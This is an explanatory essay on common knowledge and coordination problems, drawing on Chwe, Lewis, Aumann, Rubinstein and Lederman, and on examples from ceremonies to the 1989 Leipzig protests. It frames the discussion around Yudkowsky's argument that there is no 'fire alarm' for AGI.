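# How public events and broadcasts create common knowledge, and which AI events could do so

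## Coordination problems and what common knowledge is

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists use the term in this strict sense, but people who call a road closure "common knowledge" usually mean only that most drivers have heard about it. The strict sense matters because some actions are worth taking only if other people take them too. Someone deciding whether to join a protest needs to know the facts about the government, what other potential protesters know, and what they think everybody else knows.

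### Coordination problems and free-rider problems

*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001), a book on why societies hold ceremonies, starts from what game theorists call a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act only if enough others do too. Protest is the standard example. Each person may be willing to march only if the crowd is big enough to make arrests unlikely.

A coordination problem differs from a free-rider problem, also known as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person prefers not to act whatever the others do. For example, herders who share a field all want it to stay green, but each gains by letting their own animals graze a little more. The two kinds of problem can look the same because in both, a group fails to do something that would benefit all its members.

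The two differ only slightly, as this example with made-up numbers shows. Two people each decide whether to join a shared effort, and the table gives one person's payoff.

| This person's choice | The other joins | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 2 | −1 |
| Stay out (coordination problem) | 0 | 0 |
| Stay out (free-rider problem) | 3 | 0 |

Suppose this person thinks the other will join with probability p. Joining then brings 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, points on average. In the coordination problem, staying out brings 0, so joining is better when p is above one third, and the choice depends on what this person expects the other to do. In the free-rider problem, staying out brings 3p on average, which is always one point more than joining, so learning about the other person can't change the choice.

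This is why Chwe holds that people can solve a coordination problem without changing anyone's motives. Once everyone is acting, each person wants to act because the others are. A free-rider problem needs new motives, such as legal penalties, or repeated dealings in which people who shirk lose help later. The philosopher David Hume described a case in which mutual understanding does no good. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to harvest all of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) reconstructs the reasoning, the farmer with the later crop foresees that her neighbour will have no reason to return the favour once his own harvest is in. So she does not help him, he does not help her, and corn rots in both fields even though each understood the other correctly.

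People face a coordination problem when each is more willing to act as more others do, even if they want different things. Chwe imagines a protest with militants who will turn out alongside a handful of others, moderates who wait until turning out looks reasonable, and hangers-on who don't care about the cause and just like crowds. Someone may even join an arrangement she dislikes because being left outside it would be worse. Wanting to go to the beach only when it is empty is not a coordination problem, because each extra person makes the next one less willing to go.

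In practice the two problems overlap. Penalties can solve a free-rider problem, but somebody has to impose them, and people usually punish shirkers only if others will too, which is itself a coordination problem. Chwe also notes that scholars often reserve the phrase "collective action problem" for free riding, while others think coordination describes political protest better. The distinction matters here because publicity can be expected to move a group only if its members would act once they were sure the others would.

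### Private, shared and common knowledge

To show how coordination fails, Chwe describes two colleagues, here called Ruth and Tom, riding home on a bus. The crowd has separated them, with Ruth near the back door and Tom near the front. Just before their stop, a mutual acquaintance on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would enjoy it mainly for the other's company, so each wants to get off only if the other does. When the doors open, they have to decide separately.

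Suppose Ruth heard the shout but cannot see Tom. She can't tell whether he heard it too or is asleep, so she stays on the bus. She stays even if he did hear it and they both know about the drink.

Now suppose she sees Tom lift his head at the shout and look around for her, but doesn't know whether he spotted her. She knows that he knows, but for all she can tell, he is still wondering whether she heard. If he is, he will stay on, so she stays on too.

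One more level of knowledge would not settle it. Suppose Tom did spot her but isn't sure she noticed. For all he knows, she is still in doubt about him, and he can work out that if she is, she will stay put. Eye contact ends the regress. If Ruth and Tom are looking at each other when the shout comes, each sees the other hear it and sees the other watching. This establishes all the levels at once, so they get off.

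The higher levels of knowledge matter only when each person's choice depends on the other's. If the person shouting were instead Tom's boyfriend, and Tom would join him whatever Ruth did, Ruth would only need to know that Tom had heard.

Ruth has *private knowledge* if she heard the shout but does not know whether Tom did. The pair have *shared knowledge* if both heard it but at least one of them does not know that both did. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, like many authors, uses "mutual knowledge" for any case where everyone knows a fact, whatever they know about each other.) They have *common knowledge* if both heard it, both know that both heard it, both know that both know this, and so on without end. If E(A) means "everyone in the group knows A", then common knowledge of A means that E(A), E(E(A)), E(E(E(A))) and every longer string are true. With shared knowledge, E(A) is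 true but E(E(A)) is false. A belief about what other people believe is a *higher-order belief*, and Ruth and Tom do not have enough of these.

Someone who knows something can't always tell whether others know it too. If Ruth can't see Tom, she can't tell whether he is awake and knows what she knows. Everyone in a group can therefore know something and still not act on it.

Email offers the contrast in two address fields. A sender who puts fifty people in the cc field shows each of them the other forty-nine names. With bcc the same fifty people receive the same words and none of them learns who else did. Chwe quotes a woman who, after someone borrowed her mailing list, resolved to announce any new address by bcc, but who still put party guests in the open field so that they could see who else was coming. A new address is useful to each reader alone. A party is a coordination problem. (An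 open list doesn't prove that anyone read the message, so strictly what it creates is closer to *common p-belief*, the graded version of common knowledge in which "believes with probability at least p" replaces "knows" at every level.)

The two emails have the same *content*, which is the information in a message. They differ in *publicity*, which is how much a message lets its receivers know about the other receivers. For example, in 1977 Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the long-fixed price of bread in Egypt, and major riots followed. The government then gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Chwe points out that any buyer could notice that her own loaf was smaller or tasted odd, but she could not tell how many others had noticed. Unlike the shrinking loaf, the price rise was a *public event*, meaning one that cannot happen without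 everyone in the group knowing that it has happened.

### From Hume's rowers to *Rational Ritual*

David Hume described the idea long before it had a name. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise* of 1740, he wrote that two men rowing a boat follow a kind of agreement, though neither has promised the other anything. Each pulls because he expects the other to pull. Hume thought such an arrangement works when the two sides have expressed their common interest to each other and it is "known to both", and that property, language and money had developed this way. The course notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2024* (2024) contrast him with Thomas Hobbes, who believed that people without a government would gain by breaking their agreements, so only a state could make them keep their word, by changing the incentives. In modern terms, the two disagreed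 about whether social order is a coordination problem or a free-rider problem.

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling gave the coordination problem its modern form with the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store and have no plan for where to meet. The husband can't simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go wherever she expects him to go, and that depends on where she thinks he expects her to go. They can find each other if each thinks of a place so obvious that both can be sure it is obvious to both.

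The philosopher David Lewis introduced the term "common knowledge" in 1969, in *Convention*, along with the first full philosophical account of it. Because nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs, Lewis based his account on reasons to believe. Suppose something happens in plain view, so that everyone has reason to believe it happened, and suppose its happening also gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has that reason. If people can also count on one another to draw the same conclusions, every higher level follows, and nobody has to think the levels through one at a time. Lewis later called the term "unfortunate", since what people hold in this way may not be knowledge, or even true. The distinction matters because a false report that everyone hears and believes can lead a crowd to act, just as a true one can.

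Morris Friedell had produced a mathematical treatment by 1967, but the version that economists took up was Robert Aumann's, from 1976.

Chwe asks where common knowledge comes from in real societies. He argues that supporting a ruler and rebelling against one are both coordination problems, because people are more willing to do either when more others join them. To solve such problems, societies need ways to create common knowledge, and he finds them in public rituals such as ceremonies, rallies and *media events*, which are broadcasts that interrupt routine and draw a very large audience at the same time. Chwe explains the power of these rituals by their publicity. A ceremony gives each spectator a message and also lets each spectator see that the others have received it. Earlier scholars had mostly explained the power of rituals by their content, such as a king's association with the sacred,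 or by the emotion of the crowd. Chwe accepts that content matters, but on his account even a wholly unemotional, calculating person would have reason to care how many people were watching.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, brought common knowledge into the debate about AI with the example of a fire alarm. He argued that an alarm's main purpose is to create common knowledge of a fire, more than to inform each person that there is one. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, which in most people's experience turns out to be false. Yet people walk out when the alarm rings and hesitate when they see smoke.

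His evidence for the hesitation came from an experiment by the psychologists Latane and Darley (1968), described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, let smoke in through a vent until it filled the room, and watched through a one-way mirror. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it. The researchers also ran eight groups of three real participants, and someone reported the smoke in only three of those groups. If each participant had acted as they would have alone, at least one person would have reported it in about 98 percent of groups.

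Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people badly misjudge what others think. Nobody wants to be seen panicking over nothing, so each student stays outwardly calm while checking the others, who look calm for the same reason. An alarm ends this by making it common knowledge that there is a fire to react to. Everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

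The numbers are striking, but they also fit other explanations, and the AI forecaster Katja Grace has since disputed this one. A social psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, suggests that people in a group may unconsciously rely on the others to act. If so, the smoky room was closer to a free-rider problem. The actors are some evidence against this, since it is hard to rely on two people who are visibly doing nothing. But other people's calm is also evidence that the smoke is harmless, and the 10 percent figure fits that explanation as well as it fits embarrassment. The experiment didn't include an alarm, so Yudkowsky was inferring that alarms work by removing embarrassment. Years of school fire drills probably explain part of their effect.

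Yudkowsky's second claim was that there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across nearly all mental work. Every sign short of AGI itself will be open to argument, like smoke under a door. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, he wrote, the lesson was mostly that a machine could play chess by narrow methods, and sceptics could say much the same about any later milestone. He also didn't expect experts to predict when AGI would arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading AI researchers, who had just agreed that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

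He also proposed a test for anyone who felt too unsure to act. The person first imagines believing that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years, then imagines that everyone on Earth believes the same and also believes that a certain policy is the right response. If acting on that policy feels very different in the second case, the person was hesitating because of other people rather than uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

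Yudkowsky argued that no sign of AGI will be conclusive, but on his own account a fire alarm isn't conclusive evidence of fire either. It works because everyone in the building hears it at once and already knows what to do next. An event could be just as public while proving little about when AGI will arrive. To work like an alarm, it would have to reach the *relevant audience*, the group that would need to act together, whether voters, legislators, AI companies or governments. Members of that group would have to roughly agree on how to respond to the event. They would also have to face a coordination problem, since a company that would race ahead whatever its rivals did wouldn't act differently if it knew what they knew. Could a public event such as a hearing, an open letter or an accident meet these conditions?

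## How a public announcement changes what people know

People learn some facts from a public event, and they also learn something about one another. In 1976 Robert Aumann published a simple model that tracks both.

### Aumann's model

The model starts from a list of all the ways things might be, which economists call states of the world. For each person, the modeller groups together the states which that person can't tell apart. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which Tom is awake. A person knows an event has happened if it happens in every state she can't rule out.

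Chwe applies this to the two bus passengers, Ruth and Tom. When the acquaintance shouts, each of them is either awake or asleep, so there are four states: both awake, only Ruth awake, only Tom awake, and both asleep. If they are facing each other, a passenger who is awake can tell whether the other is too, but one who is asleep can't. Whenever both are awake, they both know it, so "both awake" is a public event.

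Now suppose Tom has his back to Ruth, so that she can see him but he can't see her. When both are awake, both know that Tom is awake. But Tom can't tell whether Ruth is awake, so he doesn't know whether she knows that he is. Tom's being awake is therefore shared knowledge but not common knowledge.

In the model, a public event is a set of states such that, if the true state is in the set, nobody thinks it might be outside. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) restates Aumann's definition of common knowledge. In effect, a fact is common knowledge if some public event has happened and the fact is true in every state in that event. A person can check this in a few steps instead of working through an endless list of "everyone knows that everyone knows". She starts at the true state, moves to any state that somebody can't tell apart from it, and keeps moving in the same way.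 If she can reach a state in which the fact is false, it isn't common knowledge. With Tom facing away, she can move from "both awake" to "only Tom awake", because Tom can't tell those two states apart, and then to "both asleep", because Ruth can't tell that state from "only Tom awake".

Chwe then adds payoffs. A drink together is worth 6 to each of them, getting off alone is worth 0, and staying on the bus is worth 4. Each is as likely to be awake as asleep, and a sleeper stays on. If Tom can't see Ruth, getting off brings him 6 at most half the time. That averages at most 3, which is less than the 4 he gets by staying on, so he stays on. Ruth can work this out, so she stays on too, even though she saw him hear the shout.

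If they are facing each other, getting off together becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing only her own choice. Staying on together is also an equilibrium, since neither wants to drink without the other.

### Announcing what everyone already knows

A well-known puzzle shows that people can learn from an announcement even if each of them already knew the fact announced. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a version in 1953 and noted that it was already in circulation. The characters are usually children with mud on their foreheads, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses diners with barbecue sauce on their faces.

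Ann, Ben and Cara all have muddy foreheads. Each can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father tells all three together that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks repeatedly whether anyone knows that their own forehead is muddy, and they answer at the same time. They are honest, they reason perfectly, and all this is common knowledge among them. Nobody says yes the first two times he asks, but all three say yes the third time.

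If only Cara were muddy, she would see two clean foreheads and say yes the first time. If only Ben and Cara were muddy, each would see one muddy forehead and wait for its owner to say yes. When that didn't happen, each would realise that their own forehead was muddy too, and say yes the second time. Ann sees two muddy foreheads, so she waits for Ben and Cara to say yes the second time. They don't, because each of them can also see mud on Ann, and so she realises that she is muddy. Ben and Cara reason in the same way.

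In Aumann's terms there are eight states, one for each combination of clean and muddy foreheads. A child can't tell apart two states that differ only in that child's own forehead. Each public event removes some of the states:

| What happens | States that remain |
|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | All eight |
| He says that at least one child is muddy | The seven with one, two or three muddy children |
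| Nobody says yes the first time | The four with two or three muddy children |
| Nobody says yes the second time | The one with three muddy children |

The father's announcement rules out only the state in which all three children are clean, and every child could already see that at least one was muddy. Every child also knew that every child knew this. Ann, for example, could see that Ben and Cara were each looking at a muddy forehead. But Ann did not know that Ben knew that Cara knew it. As far as Ann knew, she might be clean. If she was, Ben would think that he might be clean too. And if both were clean, Cara would see no mud and might think that nobody was muddy. If A is "at least one child is muddy", then before the announcement E(A) and E(E(A)) were true and E(E(E(A))) was false. The announcement made E(E(E(A))) true, along with every higher level.

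If he had whispered the same sentence to each child in secret, none of them would have learned anything, and they could have stayed silent all day. The children's silence has to be public too. Ann learns about her own forehead only because she knows Ben and Cara both noticed that nobody said yes.

Real people are less reliable than these children. If Ann suspects that Ben is slow or isn't listening, she learns nothing from his silence. But people use the first step of the reasoning all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's gown. She glares at him, and he says that it was his fault. He already knows this and can see from her face that she knows it too, but by saying it aloud he makes sure she knows that he knows.

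### Why many levels of knowledge can fall short

An announcement can add a level of knowledge, but a puzzle from computer science suggests that people can't build up enough levels by sending messages back and forth. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but whoever attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by sending messengers through enemy lines, and any messenger may fail to arrive.

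The first general sends the second a message to attack at dawn. He can't know that it arrived, so he won't attack until he hears back. The second general sends a confirmation, but she doesn't know whether that arrived, so she waits for him to confirm that he received it. However many messages get through, the sender of the last one doesn't know whether it arrived.

No cleverer plan will help. Suppose a plan has the generals attack after, say, ten messages and ensures that neither ever attacks alone. The sender of the tenth message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. Since he must not attack alone, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The tenth message is therefore unnecessary, and the same argument rules out the ninth and every earlier one. The only perfectly safe plans are to attack without exchanging any messages or never to attack.

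Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even people willing to take some risk, as real commanders are, can fail to coordinate in the same way as the generals. His players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which. In a simplified version, Lizzi and Joanna each decide whether to go out to a meeting place. On bad days, which are 51 percent of days, anyone who goes out loses 3 points, whatever the other does. On good days, each gains 2 points if both go, but anyone who goes alone loses 3. Staying home always scores 0.

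Only Lizzi finds out what kind of day it is. On good days, her computer automatically emails Joanna's. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until a message is lost, which happens to 1 percent of them. Each woman can see how many messages her own computer has sent.

On a good day, if Lizzi thinks Joanna will go with probability p, she can expect to gain 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average by going. Going is worthwhile only if p is at least 0.6.

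If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, it is a bad day and she stays home. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* gives two possibilities. Either it is a bad day (probability 0.51), or it is a good day and Lizzi's message was lost (0.49 times 0.01, or about 0.005). Joanna is 99 percent sure that it is a bad day, so she stays home too.

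If Lizzi's computer has sent exactly one message and received no reply, either her message was lost (a 1 percent chance) or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation was lost (a 0.99 percent chance). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna has sent nothing and is staying home. The chance that Joanna will go is therefore less than half, which is below 0.6, so Lizzi stays home. If Joanna's computer has sent exactly one message, she can reason the same way about Lizzi, and the argument repeats for two messages, three messages and so on. With these numbers, the computers exchange about a hundred messages on an average good day. Both women still stay home, even though by the end they have dozens of levels of "she knows that I know" that both would gain by going.

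This result assumes perfect reasoners and depends on the details of the game. Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, points out that the messages in Rubinstein's game are sent automatically and don't reduce anyone's payoff. If people choose whether to reply, or if replying reduces their payoff, there are equilibria in which they act after a limited number of messages. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, shows that the result still holds with more realistic timing, and for groups of more than two whose members meet publicly but never all at once. A series of separate meetings may therefore fail where one meeting of the whole group would have succeeded.

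### Common p-belief

In the email game, whatever number Lizzi sees on her screen, she thinks it slightly more likely than not that Joanna is one step behind her, so having more than a hundred levels wouldn't help. If she were fairly sure that Joanna was in the same position as her, she could go, even without being certain.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, made this idea exact with common p-belief, which replaces knowledge at every level with belief of probability at least p. They also gave a test that, like the one for common knowledge, avoids checking the levels one by one. Suppose that whenever a certain event happens, everyone believes with probability at least p both that it happened and that the fact is true. Then the fact is common p-belief whenever that event happens. When an event is public, everyone believes with probability 1 that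 it happened.

Suppose two people are deciding whether to join a gathering. The payoffs are those of a good day in the email game: 2 for joining if the other joins, −3 for joining alone, and 0 for staying home. Joining is again worthwhile if the other joins with probability at least 0.6. In one case, the gathering is announced in a broadcast, and each viewer thinks it 80 percent likely that the other saw it too. In the other case, an organiser phones people privately, and anyone who gets a call thinks it 30 percent likely that the other got one. In both cases, anyone who doesn't get the message doesn't know where to go and stays home, and each person expects the other to join if they get the message.

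| How people hear | Chance that the other heard | Average payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 0.8 | 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1 |
| Private call | 0.3 | 2 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.5 |

Joining after getting the message is an equilibrium with the broadcast but not with the calls, even if the caller uses the same words as the broadcaster.

Someone who saw the broadcast thinks it 80 percent likely that the other person also saw it and is 80 percent confident that she did. She therefore believes with probability 0.8 that the other believes with probability 0.8 that both saw it, and the same holds at every further level. Her confidence doesn't shrink from 0.8 to 0.64 to 0.51 with each level, which would eventually leave nobody willing to go.

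How much publicity people need depends on how much they would lose by joining alone. If that loss were 9 instead of 3, perhaps because the police had started arresting people, each person would need to be about 82 percent confident that the other would join. The same broadcast would not be quite public enough to give them that confidence.

Staying home is an equilibrium in both cases. If each viewer expects the other to ignore the broadcast, anyone who goes will be alone and lose 3 points. Publicity makes it possible for people to act together, but they also need a reason to expect that others will. Sometimes a precedent is enough, even a false one. Chwe cites an example from David Lewis, in which one person tells another a story about two people who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street. If the teller and listener are separated in the same way the next day, each might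 go to Charles Street, even if neither believed the story.

Extra information can also reduce common p-belief. In one of Morris's examples, two people know only that an event is 99 percent likely. Each knows that the other has no further information, so the event is common 0.99-belief. Morris then gives each of them private information of the kind that Lizzi and Joanna get from their screens. Usually both become certain that the event has happened, but it is no longer common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because each is now unsure what the other has learned. Better-informed people may therefore be less able to act together.

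### Does anyone have common knowledge?

One objection is that nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark wrote that common belief can't describe what is in people's heads, because it would take "an infinitely large mental capacity".

There are good answers to the objection that common knowledge requires people to know infinitely many things. Lederman (2017), himself a sceptic about common knowledge, notes in *Uncommon Knowledge* that he knows there isn't exactly one unicorn, that there aren't exactly two, and so on for every number. He knows infinitely many things without effort. Sbardolini adds that the definition needn't contain an infinite list. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it and also knows that it is common knowledge. This definition refers to itself, but people can use the usual definition of a whole number, as either zero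 or the next number after a whole number, even though it does the same.

Neither answer explains how people come to have common knowledge. Lewis's account partly explains this, saying that an event in plain view gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has the same reason. Clark and Catherine Marshall offered a more psychological version. If people can make certain assumptions about each other's rationality, they can recognise a kind of situation, such as eye contact, and infer all the levels from it at once. Experiments suggest that people treat publicly witnessed events this way, though they sometimes get it wrong.

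Chwe illustrates such a mistake with a story from a Xerox research laboratory where cameras and monitors linked staff offices. A psychologist and a male colleague were both changing for jujitsu, and he hung his jacket over his camera. Her screen went blank, and she assumed that because she couldn't see him, he couldn't see her, though her own camera was still on. She had applied a rule that works face to face, where seeing and being seen usually go together, rather than losing track of layers of "he knows that I know". If Clark and Marshall are right, people should be good at judging what is common knowledge in familiar settings and worse at it in new ones.

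Lederman's own argument is harder to answer, because it applies even to perfect reasoners. He imagines two of them, Roman and Columba, on a game show. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100-centimetre mast, then replace it with another boat. If the new mast is taller and both press a button, each wins $1,000. If it isn't taller, or if only one of them presses, anyone who pressed pays $100. The new mast is 300 centimetres tall, and both can see it and each other clearly. If anything is common knowledge, it should be that this mast is taller than 100 centimetres.

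But nobody's eyesight is exact. Lederman supposes that people comparing two masts that differ by 3 percent pick the taller one correctly 80 percent of the time, which isn't reliable enough to count as knowing. So if the mast looks 300 centimetres tall to Roman, for all he knows it looks 3 percent shorter to Columba, or 291 centimetres. If it does look 291 to her, for all she knows it looks about 282 to him. Roman can follow this reasoning, so he can't rule out that, for all Columba knows, the mast looks 282 centimetres tall to him. After 37 such steps the figure is about 97. Around the thirty-eighth level, they no longer know that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres, so this isn't common knowledge, which requires knowledge at every level.

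The argument applies to more than masts. If small differences in shape and colour also build up, then at some level the players don't know that they are looking at a boat. Small differences in the sound of a spoken announcement would likewise build up until, at some level, nobody knew that the speaker had uttered words. Lederman even argues that, for all Roman and Columba know at a high enough level, one of them is a rock. Since rocks know nothing, the two would then have no common knowledge of anything.

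He thinks the argument makes it worth taking seriously that ordinary people never have common knowledge, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. The argument assumes that the hosts have publicly taught the players how inexact their eyesight is, and few people have had that lesson.

Lederman rejects the reply that people need only common p-belief, so that Roman could be very confident at every level that the mast is taller than 100 centimetres, even if he doesn't know it at the thirty-eighth. The theorems showing why common p-belief matters assume that other things are common certainty, such as the payoffs and the players' rationality. Lederman argues that if those can be common certainty, so can the facts about eyesight, and that a version of his argument also applies to common p-belief. The broadcast example is open to this complaint because it assumes that both people are sure of the payoffs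 and the 80 percent figure, and sure that the other is sure. The sums are right for anyone who has those beliefs, but they don't show that real viewers have them.

Other philosophers reject one of Lederman's steps. Sbardolini discusses the reply that people sometimes know a thing couldn't look any different to someone else, in which case the chain never starts. Thomason groups objections like Lederman's with scepticism in general, which calls for a philosophical remedy rather than a technical one. Most people think they know they have hands, even though they can't rule out every far-fetched story in which they don't. Perhaps they can also know that a companion sees the boat in front of them both, as long as nobody has a serious reason to doubt it.

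Sbardolini thinks these replies don't go far enough, partly because a similar difficulty follows from Aumann's best-known theorem. Aumann proved that if two people start with the same beliefs, update them by the rules of probability, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates of how likely something is, those estimates must be the same. In real life, people who know each other's views still disagree. They may have started with different beliefs, but they may also lack common knowledge of each other's estimates.

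Sbardolini's solution is to accept that ordinary people never have common knowledge. Only ideally rational people do, because they never disagree and always know how things look to one another. Sbardolini says the email game rules out the usual view of common knowledge as a harmless simplification, like a frictionless surface in physics. An object slides further when there is less friction, so the simplified case is close to the real one. But in the email game, Lizzi and Joanna are no closer to going out after a thousand messages than after one.

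This saves the theory, but by Sbardolini's own account, theorising about ideally rational people doesn't lead to predictions about how ordinary people will behave. Chwe wants to explain why real crowds respond to ceremonies and broadcasts, so he can't accept this solution without giving up much of that aim.

Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, would drop the levels. She points out that tracking even a few levels should be hard, yet chatting with a friend feels effortless. On her view, a group has common knowledge when its members are united in a single state of knowing, much as one person combines sight and touch. They reach this state through two-way signals, such as eye contact or a listener's nods to show that she accepts what the speaker has just said. This account fits conversation well, but it is less clear how it would apply to a television audience, whose members exchange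 no signals while they watch.

Whatever the answer, Roman and Columba should obviously press their buttons. Lederman takes this as evidence that people don't need common knowledge to coordinate. Roman needs good reason to think that Columba will press, and he can get that from experience. When people have looked at something together, checked that the others were looking too, and could all see which actions would be best for everyone, they have usually done their part. Lederman compares this with opening an unfamiliar door, where people can usually tell how to turn the knob because they have turned so many others.

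On this account, a public event still helps people act together, because they have learned to expect action from others who are visibly paying attention to the same thing. But it would help most when it resembled earlier events that people had acted on. If an event had no precedent, everyone might notice it, and see everyone else notice it, and still not know what the others would do.

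## Ceremonies and gatherings: seeing that others are watching

When people gather, each can see who else has come and whether they are paying attention. Chwe illustrates the advantage with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a group can catch a stag only if everyone joins in, while anyone can catch a rabbit alone. If the hunters pass a plan along by word of mouth, none of them can be sure it has reached all the others. At a meeting, they all hear the plan and see each other hear it. Chwe thinks many seemingly decorative features of ceremonies help in the same way.

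### Circles, repetition and dancing

In a circle facing inwards, everyone can see everyone else's face, whereas in rows facing a stage, most people see the backs of heads. The circle is as close as a large group can come to eye contact. Chwe's oldest example is the kiva, a round, partly underground room built in prehistoric times in what is now the southwestern United States. Some kivas had a stone bench along the wall. Most scholars think villages used the largest ones for rituals that brought different families together, but the builders left no account of why they chose a circle.

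The organisers of festivals during the French Revolution loved amphitheatres. De Wailly, a contemporary observer, wrote that each spectator, seen by all the others, added to the pleasure of the whole audience. Others liked the circular shape because it stood for unanimity. Chwe's best evidence that sight lines mattered as well as symbolism is that revolutionaries who turned churches into temples closed off the side chapels with flags, hangings and foliage, leaving a space that people could take in at a glance.

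Ritual speech repeats itself far more than it needs to just to convey a message. The anthropologist Maurice Bloch thought that fixed wording gave the speaker control, since "you cannot argue with a song". Chwe thinks the repetition helps listeners work out what other people have heard. Someone who daydreams through the first half of a repetitive chant but listens to the second half still knows what was in the first, and knows that anyone who drifts off later will have heard the same thing. Repeating a ritual every year does this across generations, because the young know they are hearing what the old once heard.

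Dancing makes inattention visible. A person in a crowd can look at the speaker while thinking about dinner, but a distracted dancer soon misses a step and spoils the pattern. If a hundred people are dancing in time, each can tell that the other ninety-nine are paying attention.

### Why rulers hold ceremonies

Chwe treats obeying a ruler as a coordination problem, and fear alone can make it one. The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that if each man in a group believes all the others will obey someone who claims to be their superior, they will all obey, even if nothing else supports the claim. The political scientist James Scott imagined landlords who have lost much of their power to punish their tenants but still parade their weapons and celebrate past crackdowns. If all the tenants take this display seriously, the landlords have as much power as they appear to have.

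A ruler who wants everyone to see that everyone else obeys can fit only so many people into one square. Royal progresses, in which a monarch toured the country with ceremony, got round this limit because people in each town knew that people elsewhere on the route had seen the same spectacle or soon would. Vincent Crawford, a game theorist who reviewed Chwe's book favourably, considered progresses medieval rulers' only substitute for gathering the whole kingdom in one place.

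The French revolutionaries also introduced the metric system and a ten-day week. Switching to new measures is a coordination problem too, since a trader wants to use the same units as her customers. Chwe suggests the change helped the new government because people who couldn't tell how many of their neighbours supported the government could at least see them using the new weights.

The same publicity can help rebels. The anthropologist Abner Cohen described the Friday midday prayer in Islam as both a show of allegiance to the existing order and an ideal occasion for starting a revolt, because it brings all the men of a community together. In January 2011, when Egyptians were protesting against President Mubarak, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that more protests were expected after that week's Friday prayers. Public executions carried a similar risk, because the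 authorities couldn't stop people in the crowd from seeing one another's anger. The philosopher Michel Foucault wrote that crowds brought to watch the state's power sometimes snatched the condemned man from the executioner.

Prisons have the same difficulty. Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a design from the 1790s, put the cells in a circle around a guard tower, with blinds and smoked glass to hide the guards. Most writers say the prisoners would behave because they never knew whether anyone was watching. Chwe adds a second reason for hiding the guards. If a guard fell asleep in an open tower, every prisoner would see it and know that all the others could see it too. Joseph Ragen, who ran Stateville prison in Illinois from 1936 to 1961, had open towers in the middle of his round cell houses. He told visitors that every prisoner could see when the guard's back was turned, so he posted more guards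 elsewhere.

### Leipzig, 1989

In Leipzig, a regular gathering let people demonstrate without anyone having to announce a protest. East Germany's government had violently put down a revolt by 500,000 people in 1953. Lohmann (1997) writes in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* that mass demonstrations were unheard of from then until 1989. Calling for one was dangerous, and courts sent many activists to prison for several months.

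But from 1982 the Nikolai Church in the city centre held prayers for peace every Monday from five to six o'clock. According to Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations*, an online history, church premises were relatively protected, so people could voice their anger there before they could do so on the street. By mid-1989, Leipzigers knew that a crowd would come out of the church at about six. Anyone who wanted to protest could go there then and expect others to have thought of the same place. The prayers gave protesters a set time as well as the kind of obvious meeting place that Schelling's couple in the department store needed.

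About 1,200 people gathered at the church on 4 September, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party). Three weeks later, police blocked the roads to the market after the prayers. The crowd went the other way, joined people waiting in the side streets, and marched along the ring road. The people in the side streets hadn't been at the service, but they knew when it ended. About 5,000 people marched, according to *September 25, 1989*, by the local museum Runde Ecke Leipzig. People demonstrated on each of the next twelve Mondays. The crowds peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

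The Leipzig protests seem to have needed little organising. *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* (Opp and Gern, 1993) credited political events and coordinating mechanisms that already existed. Opp called it a revolution without revolutionaries, and the timing of the opposition's meetings supports him to some extent. The leaders of Leipzig's new opposition groups met on 24 September and agreed to meet again on 22 October, by which time Erich Honecker, the country's leader, had already lost power.

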